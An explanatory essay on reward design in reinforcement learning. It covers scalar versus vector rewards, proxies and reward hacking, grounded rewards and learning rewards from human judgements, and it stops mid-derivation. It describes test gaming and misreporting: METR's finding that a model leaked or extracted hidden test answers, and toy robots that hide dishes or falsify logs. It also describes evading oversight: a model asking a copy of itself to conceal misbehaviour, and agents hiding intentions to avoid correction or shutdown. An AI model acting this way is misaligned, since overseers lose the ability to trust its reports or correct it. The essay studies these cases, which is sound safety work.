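A scalar reward that draws on memory can express many goals that a Markov reward cannot, but it is still one number, and most agents outside board games have several objectives. Even the squirrel has several possible rewards, such as survival time and freedom from pain. Vamplew and colleagues infer that an agent with a scalar reward must pursue either one of these or some combination of them, and they think combining them loses something. With a vector reward, the agent could work out the trade-offs itself.

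Silver and his co-authors had already said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

where Rᵢ is the reward for objective i and the weight wᵢ sets how much a unit of it counts.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Suppose a robot tends an allotment for two neighbours, one of whom eats only beans and the other only peas. One of its three policies, mixed planting, does badly because the plants crowd each other. Let w be the weight on beans and 1 − w the weight on peas.

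| Policy | Beans (kg) | Peas (kg) | Weighted sum | Smaller harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All beans | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| All peas | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Mixed planting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any w between 0 and 1, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so no weighted sum selects mixed planting. All three outcomes are still on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

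On a graph with beans on one axis and peas on the other, mixed planting lies below the straight line that joins the other two policies. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the far corner at a fixed angle and choosing the first point it touches. Whatever the angle, the ruler touches one of the other two policies before it reaches mixed planting. Vamplew and colleagues note that this is a well-known limit of linear weighting. If mixed planting gave 6 kg of each crop, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

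Someone who cares about the worse-served neighbour each season will prefer mixed planting, and a single number can express this preference. The owner gives the robot a reward only at the end of the season, equal to the smaller of the two harvests, so mixed planting returns 4 and the other two options return 0. The robot could instead receive a reward whenever the smaller total rises, if it keeps a running total of each crop.

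If only long-run averages matter, mixed planting is no longer the best policy. A robot that alternates between all beans and all peas produces an average of 5 kg of each per season, which beats 4. The two standards differ in the order of averaging and taking the minimum. If G₁ and G₂ are a season's harvests and E stands for the average over possible outcomes, they are:

- the average of the smaller harvest, E[min(G₁, G₂)]
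- the smaller of the average harvests, min(E[G₁], E[G₂])

A coin toss between all beans and all peas scores 0 if the standard is the average of the smaller harvest, and 5 if it is the smaller of the average harvests. A scalar reward can express the first standard, because it averages a number attached to each season. The second standard ranks the coin toss above both all beans and all peas, which it ranks equally. This violates independence in the same way as the parent with one sweet. An equally weighted sum gives 5 to all beans, to all peas and to any alternation between them. This sum correctly rules out mixed planting but gives the robot no reason to alternate.

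People who talk about long-run averages often care about what actually happens over a long period. If the neighbours want to do equally well over ten seasons, the owner can set the robot's reward to the smaller of their two totals for that period. Alternation then gives a reward of 50, and mixed planting gives 40.

Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several objectives. They prove that if a Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount rate, ranks all policies in the same order as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. So no such Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of a rule that maximises the worst expected return, counts how many objectives reach a threshold, or maximises one objective once another is high enough, except in degenerate cases such as one objective always being the worst. They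 compare this result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and all its members maximise expected utility and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.

The rules in this theorem depend only on expected returns, so they treat a season that yields 5 kg of each crop the same as a coin toss between 10 kg of beans and 10 kg of peas. A payment based on the smaller harvest distinguishes the two, so it can lead to mixed planting without contradicting the theorem.

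The objection therefore holds against weighted sums, and against any scalar reward when the goal depends on averages across possible runs. It fails when the goal depends on each run's outcome, because the designer can combine the separate totals with any formula and give the agent the result as its reward.

### Absolute priorities

Vamplew and colleagues point out that lexicographic goals violate continuity, so no scalar can represent them exactly. But a large finite weight on the higher-priority objective can sometimes imitate them.

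Suppose a hospital robot should first minimise wrong doses and only then save time. It chooses from a finite set of policies. Any two that differ in expected wrong doses differ by at least 0.01 a day, and no two differ by more than 30 minutes a day in time saved. A single reward then reproduces this lexicographic order exactly if it counts the minutes saved and subtracts more than 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 for each wrong dose. The smallest difference in wrong doses outweighs the largest difference in time, and time decides between policies with the same expected number of wrong doses.

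A finite penalty works only if any difference between policies in expected wrong doses has a minimum size. If the robot may choose between policies at random, the difference can be arbitrarily small, and no finite penalty will rank every mixture correctly. The best policy still scores highest, because no mixture is better than the best policy in it.

With a continuous choice, even the best policy under a weighted sum can differ from what a strict priority would require, however large the weight. Suppose a car's benefit from speed v is v and its risk of injuring someone is v², with a weight W on risk. The car then maximises v − Wv², and its best speed is 1/(2W), which shrinks as W grows but never reaches zero. A strict priority for safety would keep the car parked. Few people who say that safety comes first want that, so this example seems to count more against lexicographic goals than against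 scalar rewards.

A very large weight also makes learning harder. With the hospital robot's penalty at 3,000 minutes, an error of 0.01 in its estimate of wrong doses has the same effect as 30 minutes of saved time, so small errors can outweigh what it has learned about speed. Keeping the objectives separate avoids this problem, since the robot can compare wrong doses first and times afterwards, but it must still decide when two uncertain estimates are close enough to count as equal.

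### When priorities change

Of the arguments Vamplew and colleagues make, the one about flexibility depends least on unusual goals. A self-driving car might have two routes: the motorway, which takes 60 minutes and 6 litres of fuel, and the back road, which takes 75 minutes and 4 litres. If the owner values a litre at 5 minutes, the motorway totals 60 + 30 = 90 minutes and the back road 75 + 20 = 95. If fuel becomes more expensive and a litre is worth 10 minutes, the totals become 120 and 115, so the car should switch to the back road.

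A car that has learned only the totals 90 and 95 cannot work this out, because many combinations of time and fuel give the same totals. It has to learn again under the new reward. A car that has learned the time and fuel for each route separately can switch at once. In the general method, called multi-policy learning, the agent follows the policy that suits its current priorities while also learning about policies that would suit other priorities.

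This does not quite show that a scalar reward is insufficient. Besides its reward, the car can observe its fuel gauge and the price of fuel. If the price varies during training and the reward takes it into account, a scalar-reward agent can learn a policy that depends on the price. It would struggle much more with an objective that had never affected its reward, since it would have had no particular reason to learn about that objective. A multi-objective agent would have an advantage there only if someone had included the objective in its reward vector.

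The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and his co-authors regard methods for several objectives as specialised, and say that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also cover the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so an agent built for vectors can handle a scalar, but not the reverse.

Vectors are a more general way to record what happened, but they don't determine which outcome the agent should choose, because neither (10, 0) nor (4, 4) is greater than the other. The agent needs some rule for ranking them, and if the ranking satisfies the four axioms, following that rule amounts to maximising one number. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the objectives are combined in the reward, before the agent learns, or in the agent, when it chooses.

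### The disputed abilities

Vamplew and colleagues dispute the accounts of social intelligence, full human language and generalisation, and have reservations about the account of perception. Even where they concede that a scalar reward is enough, they think several rewards might make learning more efficient.

Perception involves a trade-off between the harm from a mistake and the time and effort of looking more carefully. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this trade-off may be nonlinear or change over time. An animal with failing eyesight, for example, may do better to run from an unclear shape than to study it. But its goal is still to survive. Looking and running both matter because they affect whether it gets eaten, so a scalar reward for survival would already favour running sooner.

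In social life, agents with different needs have to find a compromise they can all accept, and each may have to weigh its present gains against how others will treat it later. Vamplew and colleagues add that games with several objectives per player may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. An ordinary game, in which each player has one objective, always has such an equilibrium. This shows that games with several objectives per player are harder to analyse, but not that an agent with one objective would fail to understand its neighbours, whose needs are facts about its environment and affect its reward.

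Vamplew and colleagues make a similar argument about language. They cite research in which reward-maximising agents developed compositional languages, building messages out of reusable parts, but doubt that this extends to the full range of human speech, in which a person may want to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust. Yet a speaker who maximises a single return over a long enough period has a reason to protect that trust, because it is valuable later, for example when the friend decides whether to help. The number of objectives doesn't settle whether this would produce everything people do with language, which remains an open question.

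Generalisation to new tasks is the strongest of the four cases, because it rests on the same point about flexibility as the two routes. An agent that has observed only its current reward has little basis for adapting when that reward changes greatly. A scalar may well be enough for the narrower kind of generalisation that Silver and his co-authors describe, in which the agent meets new situations during one long life while its reward stays the same.

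### Drives and dopamine

If vector rewards are better, we might expect evolution to have produced them, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that it did. Evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst, social bonding and sex. Even a single nutrient can involve several signals. Receptors on the tongue, signals from the gut and detectors of salt concentration in the blood all help regulate how much salt an animal eats.

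They conclude that these objectives cannot be reduced to one, partly because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They think this difference prevents a single reward signal from combining the two. That doesn't seem to follow, since a scalar reward can fall sharply at the moment of injury and slowly as the stomach empties. Different discount rates for the two drives would be a real difficulty, but the agent can handle them by remembering how far it has discounted each.

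Nor is it a problem that food is worth more to a hungry animal. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent tries to keep its internal levels of food, water and other resources at healthy set points. Its reward is the reduction in a combined measure of its deficits, which researchers call drive. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, use the formula

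D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + …)

where dᵢ is the distance of level i from its set point. An animal that is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water has a drive of √(256 + 1) ≈ 16.03. One unit of food lowers this to √(81 + 1) ≈ 9.06, for a reward of about 7. One unit of water lowers it only to 16, for a reward of 0.03. The animal has two needs whose relative value changes as it eats and drinks, yet its reward is a single number. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same general approach to diet.

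Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may look like a physical form of this single number. The leading theory, however, is that dopamine neurons report errors in the prediction of reward, and not reward itself. In the standard formula, the error is

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where R is the reward just received, V(s) is the return that the animal expected a moment ago and V(s′) is the return it expects now. Suppose that a tone comes one step before a drop of water worth 1, and that γ = 0.9. At first the mouse expects nothing, so the water produces an error of 1. Once the mouse has learned what the tone means, the fully predicted water produces no error, while the tone itself, if it comes as a surprise, produces an error of 0.9. If the water then fails to arrive, the error is −1. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports this theory at the level of cells. When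 the researchers stimulated certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, the response of dopamine neurons closely matched γV(s′) − V(s).

An animal with a single error signal could still have several objectives, because R could combine innate rewards for food, water and company. Recent recordings also suggest that the signal is less uniform than the theory assumed.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate each of four odours with water that arrived after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They recorded 50 dopamine neurons and estimated from each one's responses how steeply it discounted delayed water. Discount rates varied widely between neurons, and a neuron's rate in this task correlated with its rate in another task, so the rate appears to be a property of the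 cell. By combining the neurons' responses to an odour, the group could estimate when the mouse expected the water. A model with one discount rate for all the neurons gave less accurate estimates.

An agent with several discount rates can separate the size of a reward from its delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after two steps and a reward of 2.32 after ten steps are both worth 0.81. With γ = 0.6, they are worth 0.36 and 0.014. In simulations, Masset and colleagues found that an agent with three discount rates could report a reward's delay regardless of its size, even before the agent had finished learning. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* describes similar variety in the rat brain, with longer time horizons in the ventral striatum and shorter ones in the dorsolateral striatum.

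Different dopamine neurons also respond to different features of a complex environment, though they respond more alike when the reward arrives. According to the feature-specific prediction error model, each neuron signals a prediction error for a different part of the brain's description of the animal's situation.

These findings are evidence against the idea that the brain broadcasts one scalar error to every neuron. They are weaker evidence that the brain has several objectives, because the mice in the odour task worked for one kind of reward, water. Their neurons encoded many predictions about that reward, but an agent with a scalar reward could make many predictions too.

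### One learner or several

Even if one number can represent an animal's needs, separate learners might satisfy them better. Dulberg and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. The agent could see the resources in the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its levels fell.

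One version of the agent used a single neural network and the combined drive formula. The modular version used four smaller networks, one for each resource, with about the same total number of parameters (1.09 million). Each network received a reward based only on its own resource and scored every possible move. The agent added the four scores for each move and usually made the move with the highest total.

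The single network did better when the agent began with a longer period of random moves, up to 10,000 steps. With almost no random exploration, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's pursuit of its own goal provides exploration for the others. When the agent goes to the food because it is hungry, for example, the network responsible for water learns about a part of the grid that the agent would not have visited for water alone.

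Halfway through another test, researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-network agent let them drift and showed no clear recovery.

The drive formula may explain much of this second result. A level of 20 is 15 units from its set point and contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Correcting a deficit of 1 in another resource reduces the combined drive from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. If all the other levels had been at their set points, the same correction would have earned a reward of 1. The disturbance therefore removed almost all of the single network's reward for meeting the other three needs. Each module's reward was the reduction in its own squared deficit, so a large deficit in another resource did not shrink it. A single network rewarded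 with the sum of these four reductions would have avoided this problem and still had a scalar reward.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a fuller study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports the same kinds of advantage in a wider range of simulated environments. Modular agents explored without an added incentive. They also coped with changing environments and continued to do well as the number of needs grew, which the study attributes to this exploration and to more efficient internal representations. If these results hold in richer environments, they are a reason to doubt that one reward and one network are the best way to learn. They don't rule out that a scalar reward could produce the same abilities with more experience or a better algorithm.

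### Several scores for a language model

Developers of language models face the same choice when they want answers that are both correct and clear. They can score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, and add up the scores. A weighted rubric has the same problem as the allotment's owner. If one answer scores 10 for correctness and 0 for clarity, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both, no choice of weights will give the third the highest total, even if it is the only one a reader could use.

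The result also depends on whether the scores for separate criteria are added before or after they are normalised. In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the model generates several answers to the same question. The method normalises each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are two answers and two criteria, each worth 0 or 1, and the scores are added first. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, their totals are 0 and 1, which become −1 and +1. If the better answer meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, which also become −1 and +1, so the training signal is the same whether that answer meets one criterion or two.

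If the developer standardises each criterion separately and then adds the results, the signals are −1 and +1 when the better answer meets one criterion, and −2 and +2 when it meets both. Each answer still gets a single number, but that number now reflects how many criteria separate the two answers.

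## Writing a reward that matches the intention

A suitable reward can exist for every goal even if people are unable to write it. In principle, a designer can get any fixed policy by rewarding the right action in each state. But writing such a reward for a dishwashing robot would require knowing in advance the right movement for every plate and every stain, which nobody could do. Designers instead write a proxy, a reward that measures something easier to observe than what they want.

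### Clean kitchens and round pebbles

Silver and colleagues' second example, after the squirrel, is a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness. They argue that to keep the kitchen clean, the robot must tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where they are, follow conversations well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess. In a footnote, they suggest that a person could judge the cleanliness by looking in occasionally.

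In "Reward is Enough", Silver and his co-authors use a pebble-collecting agent to answer the worry that only a carefully constructed reward could produce intelligence. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, so it would have to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it might study the tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. It might eventually quarry rock, shape new pebbles and found a pebble-collecting company.

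The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The reward for pebbles gives the agent no reason to stop quarrying at the edge of a town. Glukhov makes the same objection about the kitchen, where a robot could maximise cleanliness permanently by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents.

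Both sides can be right, because Silver and his co-authors make a claim about an agent's abilities, while their critics worry about its aims. An agent that turned a mountain range into pebbles would show great intelligence, which is why it would be dangerous. Silver and his co-authors write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

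Glukhov also disputes the claim about abilities. A robot that empties the house doesn't need to tell a clean glass from a dirty one, or to coax the children. But it would need other abilities, such as overpowering the adults, so his example doesn't show that the reward would leave the robot stupid. An easier shortcut could have that effect. If the pebble collector could raise its count by passing the same pebble under a sensor a million times, it would have no use for tides or vehicles. Intelligence is robust to the choice of reward only if there is no easy way to earn that reward, so the designer has to choose it with some care even when the aim is intelligence of any kind.

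Glukhov proposes adding prohibitions from outside the task. The robot must start with a rule against killing, since it cannot reasonably learn this by trial and error, and someone must check the prohibitions again whenever a young child or a pet joins the household. Silver and his co-authors could accept this, because they allow for innate knowledge, but a reward for cleanliness would then describe only part of the job.

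### Hiding the dishes

Suppose a robot has 30 minutes each evening to deal with 30 dirty dishes. It takes 5 minutes to wash a dish and 1 minute to push one into a cupboard. At the end, the robot loses a point for every dirty dish in view of a camera.

| What the robot does | Dirty dishes in view | Dirty dishes in the house | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washes for 30 minutes | 24 | 24 | −24 |
| Hides for 30 minutes | 0 | 30 | 0 |

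The robot is rewarded for reducing the dirt its camera can see. In five minutes it can wash one dish or hide five, so it gets the most reward by hiding dishes and never washing any. The robot is working correctly, and the fault is in the reward. A vector reward would have the same fault unless one of its entries measured the hidden dishes.

The owner could add occasional inspections, as Silver and colleagues suggest. Suppose that on one evening in ten, chosen at random, the owner opens the cupboard and deducts P points for each dirty dish inside. Hiding all 30 dishes then loses the robot an average of 30 × 0.1 × P = 3P points, while washing them still loses it 24, so washing is better if P is more than 8. This works only while the robot can't predict the inspections and has nowhere else to put the dishes. If the owner always looks on Sundays, the robot can move the dishes to the shed on Saturday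 night. The owner can inspect the shed too, but the robot needs only one hiding place that the owner hasn't thought of.

### When is a proxy safe?

One might hope for a proxy so well chosen that an agent could maximise it without doing any harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

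J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π on one reward and lower on the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves its score on the proxy can never do worse by the true reward. The camera's reward and the owner's are hackable because they rank washing and hiding in opposite orders.

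The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot always either cleans a given room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

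Even the safe proxies fail if the robot may act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, and the robot cleans each room with a probability of 0.5. If the robot raises the probability for the attic by 0.1 and lowers the probability for the kitchen by 0.2, its expected proxy reward rises by 0.1, but its expected true reward falls by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment with Markov rewards. If the robot may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions by chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action there. We can picture each policy as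 a point on a map, with these frequencies as its coordinates, and each reward as a slope that rises steadily in one direction. Suppose the proxy rises to the north and the true reward to the north-east. Moving two steps west and one step north then increases the proxy return but decreases the true return. Such a route always exists unless the two slopes rise in the same direction or one of them is flat.

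The argument relies only on small changes to a policy, so the result also holds for much smaller sets of policies. Examples are the policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, and the policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

The result is different for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show how to find, for any true reward, an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. They gradually change the reward until two policies it ranked differently are tied, and stop before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so tying two policies ties them all. The same paper extends the impossibility result to errors in an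 agent's world model, and finds no such exception for finite lists there. The exception for rewards has limited practical use because the method starts from the true reward, which the designer was unable to write.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no learning algorithm would move from one to the other. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot may have some policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, and we don't need to worry if the robot never finds it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better definition should specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking.

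The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but only experiments can show how often hacking will occur and how bad it will be. Skalse and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers wrote proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of them. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Early success therefore gives designers little warning of a collapse.

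The theorem also makes it hard to write a reward for one narrow job. If the owner's true reward covers everything they care about, a reward for clean dishes is a proxy for it, and the pair is almost certain to be hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers may have to limit which policies the agent can use or how hard it optimises, or look for methods that don't maximise a reward.

### Cheating on coding tests

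A reward seems easy to write for computer programming, because a developer can run a program against a set of tests and give a point for each one it passes. But a program that finds the expected answers and prints them gets the same score as one that solves the problem.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran into this when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time.

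METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

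| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

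These results show that even professional test writers can't always write tests that a strong model has to pass honestly. The results are less direct evidence about reward hacking. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to using that term for cheating that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did after training. A model in use receives no reward, so cheating can't earn it any. o3 may have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded during training, but outsiders don't know whether it was. The same caution applies to METR's tests, which also took place after training. A model might even learn to cheat without ever being rewarded for it, if it learned the wrong aim from correct rewards.

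### Rewards from measurements of the world

Silver and Sutton concede that maximising one fixed signal doesn't look like a way to build an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. Their solution in 2025 was to let the user's goal determine which signals count. Many measurable quantities could serve as rewards, such as exam results, profits, heart rates, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton call these rewards "grounded" because they measure the consequences of an action rather than someone's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a person's rating of a cake is grounded if they have eaten it, but not if they are an expert who has only read the recipe.

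In the proposed scheme, a neural network takes as input the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward may combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it may be their exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are. Optimisation then happens at two levels, with the agent maximising the measurements that make up the reward and the network adjusting how they are combined to improve the user's reports.

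Suppose the reward for fitness is the number of steps in thousands plus w times the hours of sleep. One plan has the user walk 20,000 steps and sleep 5 hours, for a reward of 20 + 5w. Another has the user walk 10,000 steps and sleep 8 hours, for a reward of 10 + 8w. With w = 1, the first plan scores higher, 25 to 18. The user can correct the reward without knowing about weights. When they complain of exhaustion, the network raises w to 5, and the second plan then scores higher, 50 to 45.

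Silver and Sutton think the same process could deal with the paperclip maximiser. If people showed signs of concern, the network could change the reward before the factories used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Can users correct the reward in time?

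Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. As he reads the proposal, a neural network sets the reward by choosing weights for, say, 100 measurements. He argues that a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every one of the resulting rewards. For example, a sufficiently capable agent rewarded for its user's fitness might force them to exercise for ever.

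The fitness example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent can edit the step counter's log. It lets the user walk 2,000 steps and sleep 8 hours, but records 20,000 steps. The reward is 20 + 8w, which beats both honest plans for any positive w, so changing the weight can't fix the problem. The user feels rested and sees an impressive log, and so has no reason to complain.

Byrnes admits that he may have misread a vague proposal, and his version does seem narrower than the original. A network that observes everything between the agent and the user could do more than adjust weights. For example, it could learn to give zero reward whenever someone discovers a false log, but then the agent has a reason to avoid discovery. Silver and Sutton note that one can also treat the user's feedback as the real reward and everything else as a means to it. In that case the agent gets the most reward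 by making the user report satisfaction, whether by improving the user's health or by misleading the user about it.

Byrnes also argues that correcting rewards by trial and error would stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the corrections. Engineers today run an agent, notice that it is doing something silly, change the reward or the environment, and try again. For instance, OpenAI's boat-racing program scored points by going in circles and collecting bonuses, and its designers could have added rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time. But an agent that could foresee a correction would have a reason to avoid it, because the correction would prevent it from achieving its current goals. It might hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

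This is the stronger of his arguments, because the proposal relies on correcting mistakes after they appear. The argument assumes, however, that agents will become able to hide mistakes or resist correction before designers have removed the worst faults from their rewards. In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested the opposite, that developers may have to solve reward hacking to reach extreme capabilities at all. Byrnes guessed in the same discussion, in 2025, that AI companies would soon correct o3's dishonesty without any new ideas. METR's figures suggest that he was too optimistic. METR also reports that OpenAI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected such incidents, but said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer of them, in case that model had only learned to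 evade the monitoring.

Shorter goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, would make extreme plans less attractive. But Silver and Sutton want agents that can pursue goals for months or years, and Byrnes agrees that a truly general AI probably needs this ability.

Byrnes also doesn't expect such agents to pick up decency from the people around them. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to behave as others do, especially those they admire, and Byrnes attributes this to social drives in the brain's reward system. Without those drives, an agent would learn the facts about queues but feel no obligation to stand in one. Today's language models acquire much of their behaviour by predicting human text, so they inherit human habits directly. An agent that learns almost entirely from reward would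 have neither source of good behaviour.

Despite this, Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because he regards the human brain as a reinforcement learning system and some people are both very capable and kind. But he complains that nobody knows how the relevant part of the brain's reward works or how to write a substitute for it.

### Learning the reward from human judgements

If people can't write the reward, they may still be able to recognise good behaviour when they see it. "Reward is enough" already mentions this as a way to set goals that are hard to define. In a common method, people compare two examples of an agent's behaviour and say which is better, and a neural network learns to assign each example a score r that predicts their choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B is

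P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, for example, A's score should be about 1 higher than B's. The agent then maximises the learned score.

This spares the designer from having to describe a clean kitchen, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hidden dishes. If the judges see only the camera's pictures, they will prefer an empty worktop to one with 24 dirty plates on it, and the network will learn to reward an empty worktop. More comparisons will make the network better at predicting the judges, but they won't help it detect what is in the cupboard. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2017 experiment, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward scored this as success.

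Silver and Sutton instead object that an agent that needs experts to approve its actions in advance can't discover strategies the experts fail to appreciate, so they prefer people to report on the results of its actions. But limiting the agent this way is also a safeguard, since an agent that gets no credit for plans its judges can't follow has less reason to make them. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers aim to prevent such plans in their work on a training method called MONA. How much weight to give human approval therefore depends on whether one worries more about an agent performing poorly or about it acting in ways nobody understands.

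Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it. They also acknowledge that, up to 2022, developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking.

More limited guarantees may be possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a reward corrected with feedback is unhackable with respect to two policies: the best policy under the corrected reward and a reference policy that the designer already has. If the new policy scores higher than the reference under the corrected reward, it is no worse under the true reward. The guarantee does not cover other policies that the agent might try, but it does help with a decision designers often face,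 whether to replace the current policy with the new one.

Every version of learning from people depends on what those people can see and understand. Judges who approve plans in advance have to foresee the consequences. Users who report on results can wait for the consequences to appear, but they have to notice them and trace them to the agent while they can still undo them. The owner who finds dirty dishes in the shed can wash them and change the reward, but the kind of mistake Glukhov's kitchen robot makes leaves nobody to report it.

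## Why the same reward can teach different things

An agent trained on a reward that exactly matches the designer's intention may still learn behaviour the designer didn't intend. The agent only finds out the rewards for what it does in its training environments, and two behaviours can earn the same reward there but differ elsewhere. Many different rewards also make the same behaviour best, so nobody can work out an agent's reward just by watching it.

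### Rewards that favour the same behaviour

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so do some less obvious changes. Learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Poorly chosen rewards can keep the agent from learning the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it was rewarded for approaching its goal and lost nothing for moving away.

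Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of payment that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For a run that starts in state s₀, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

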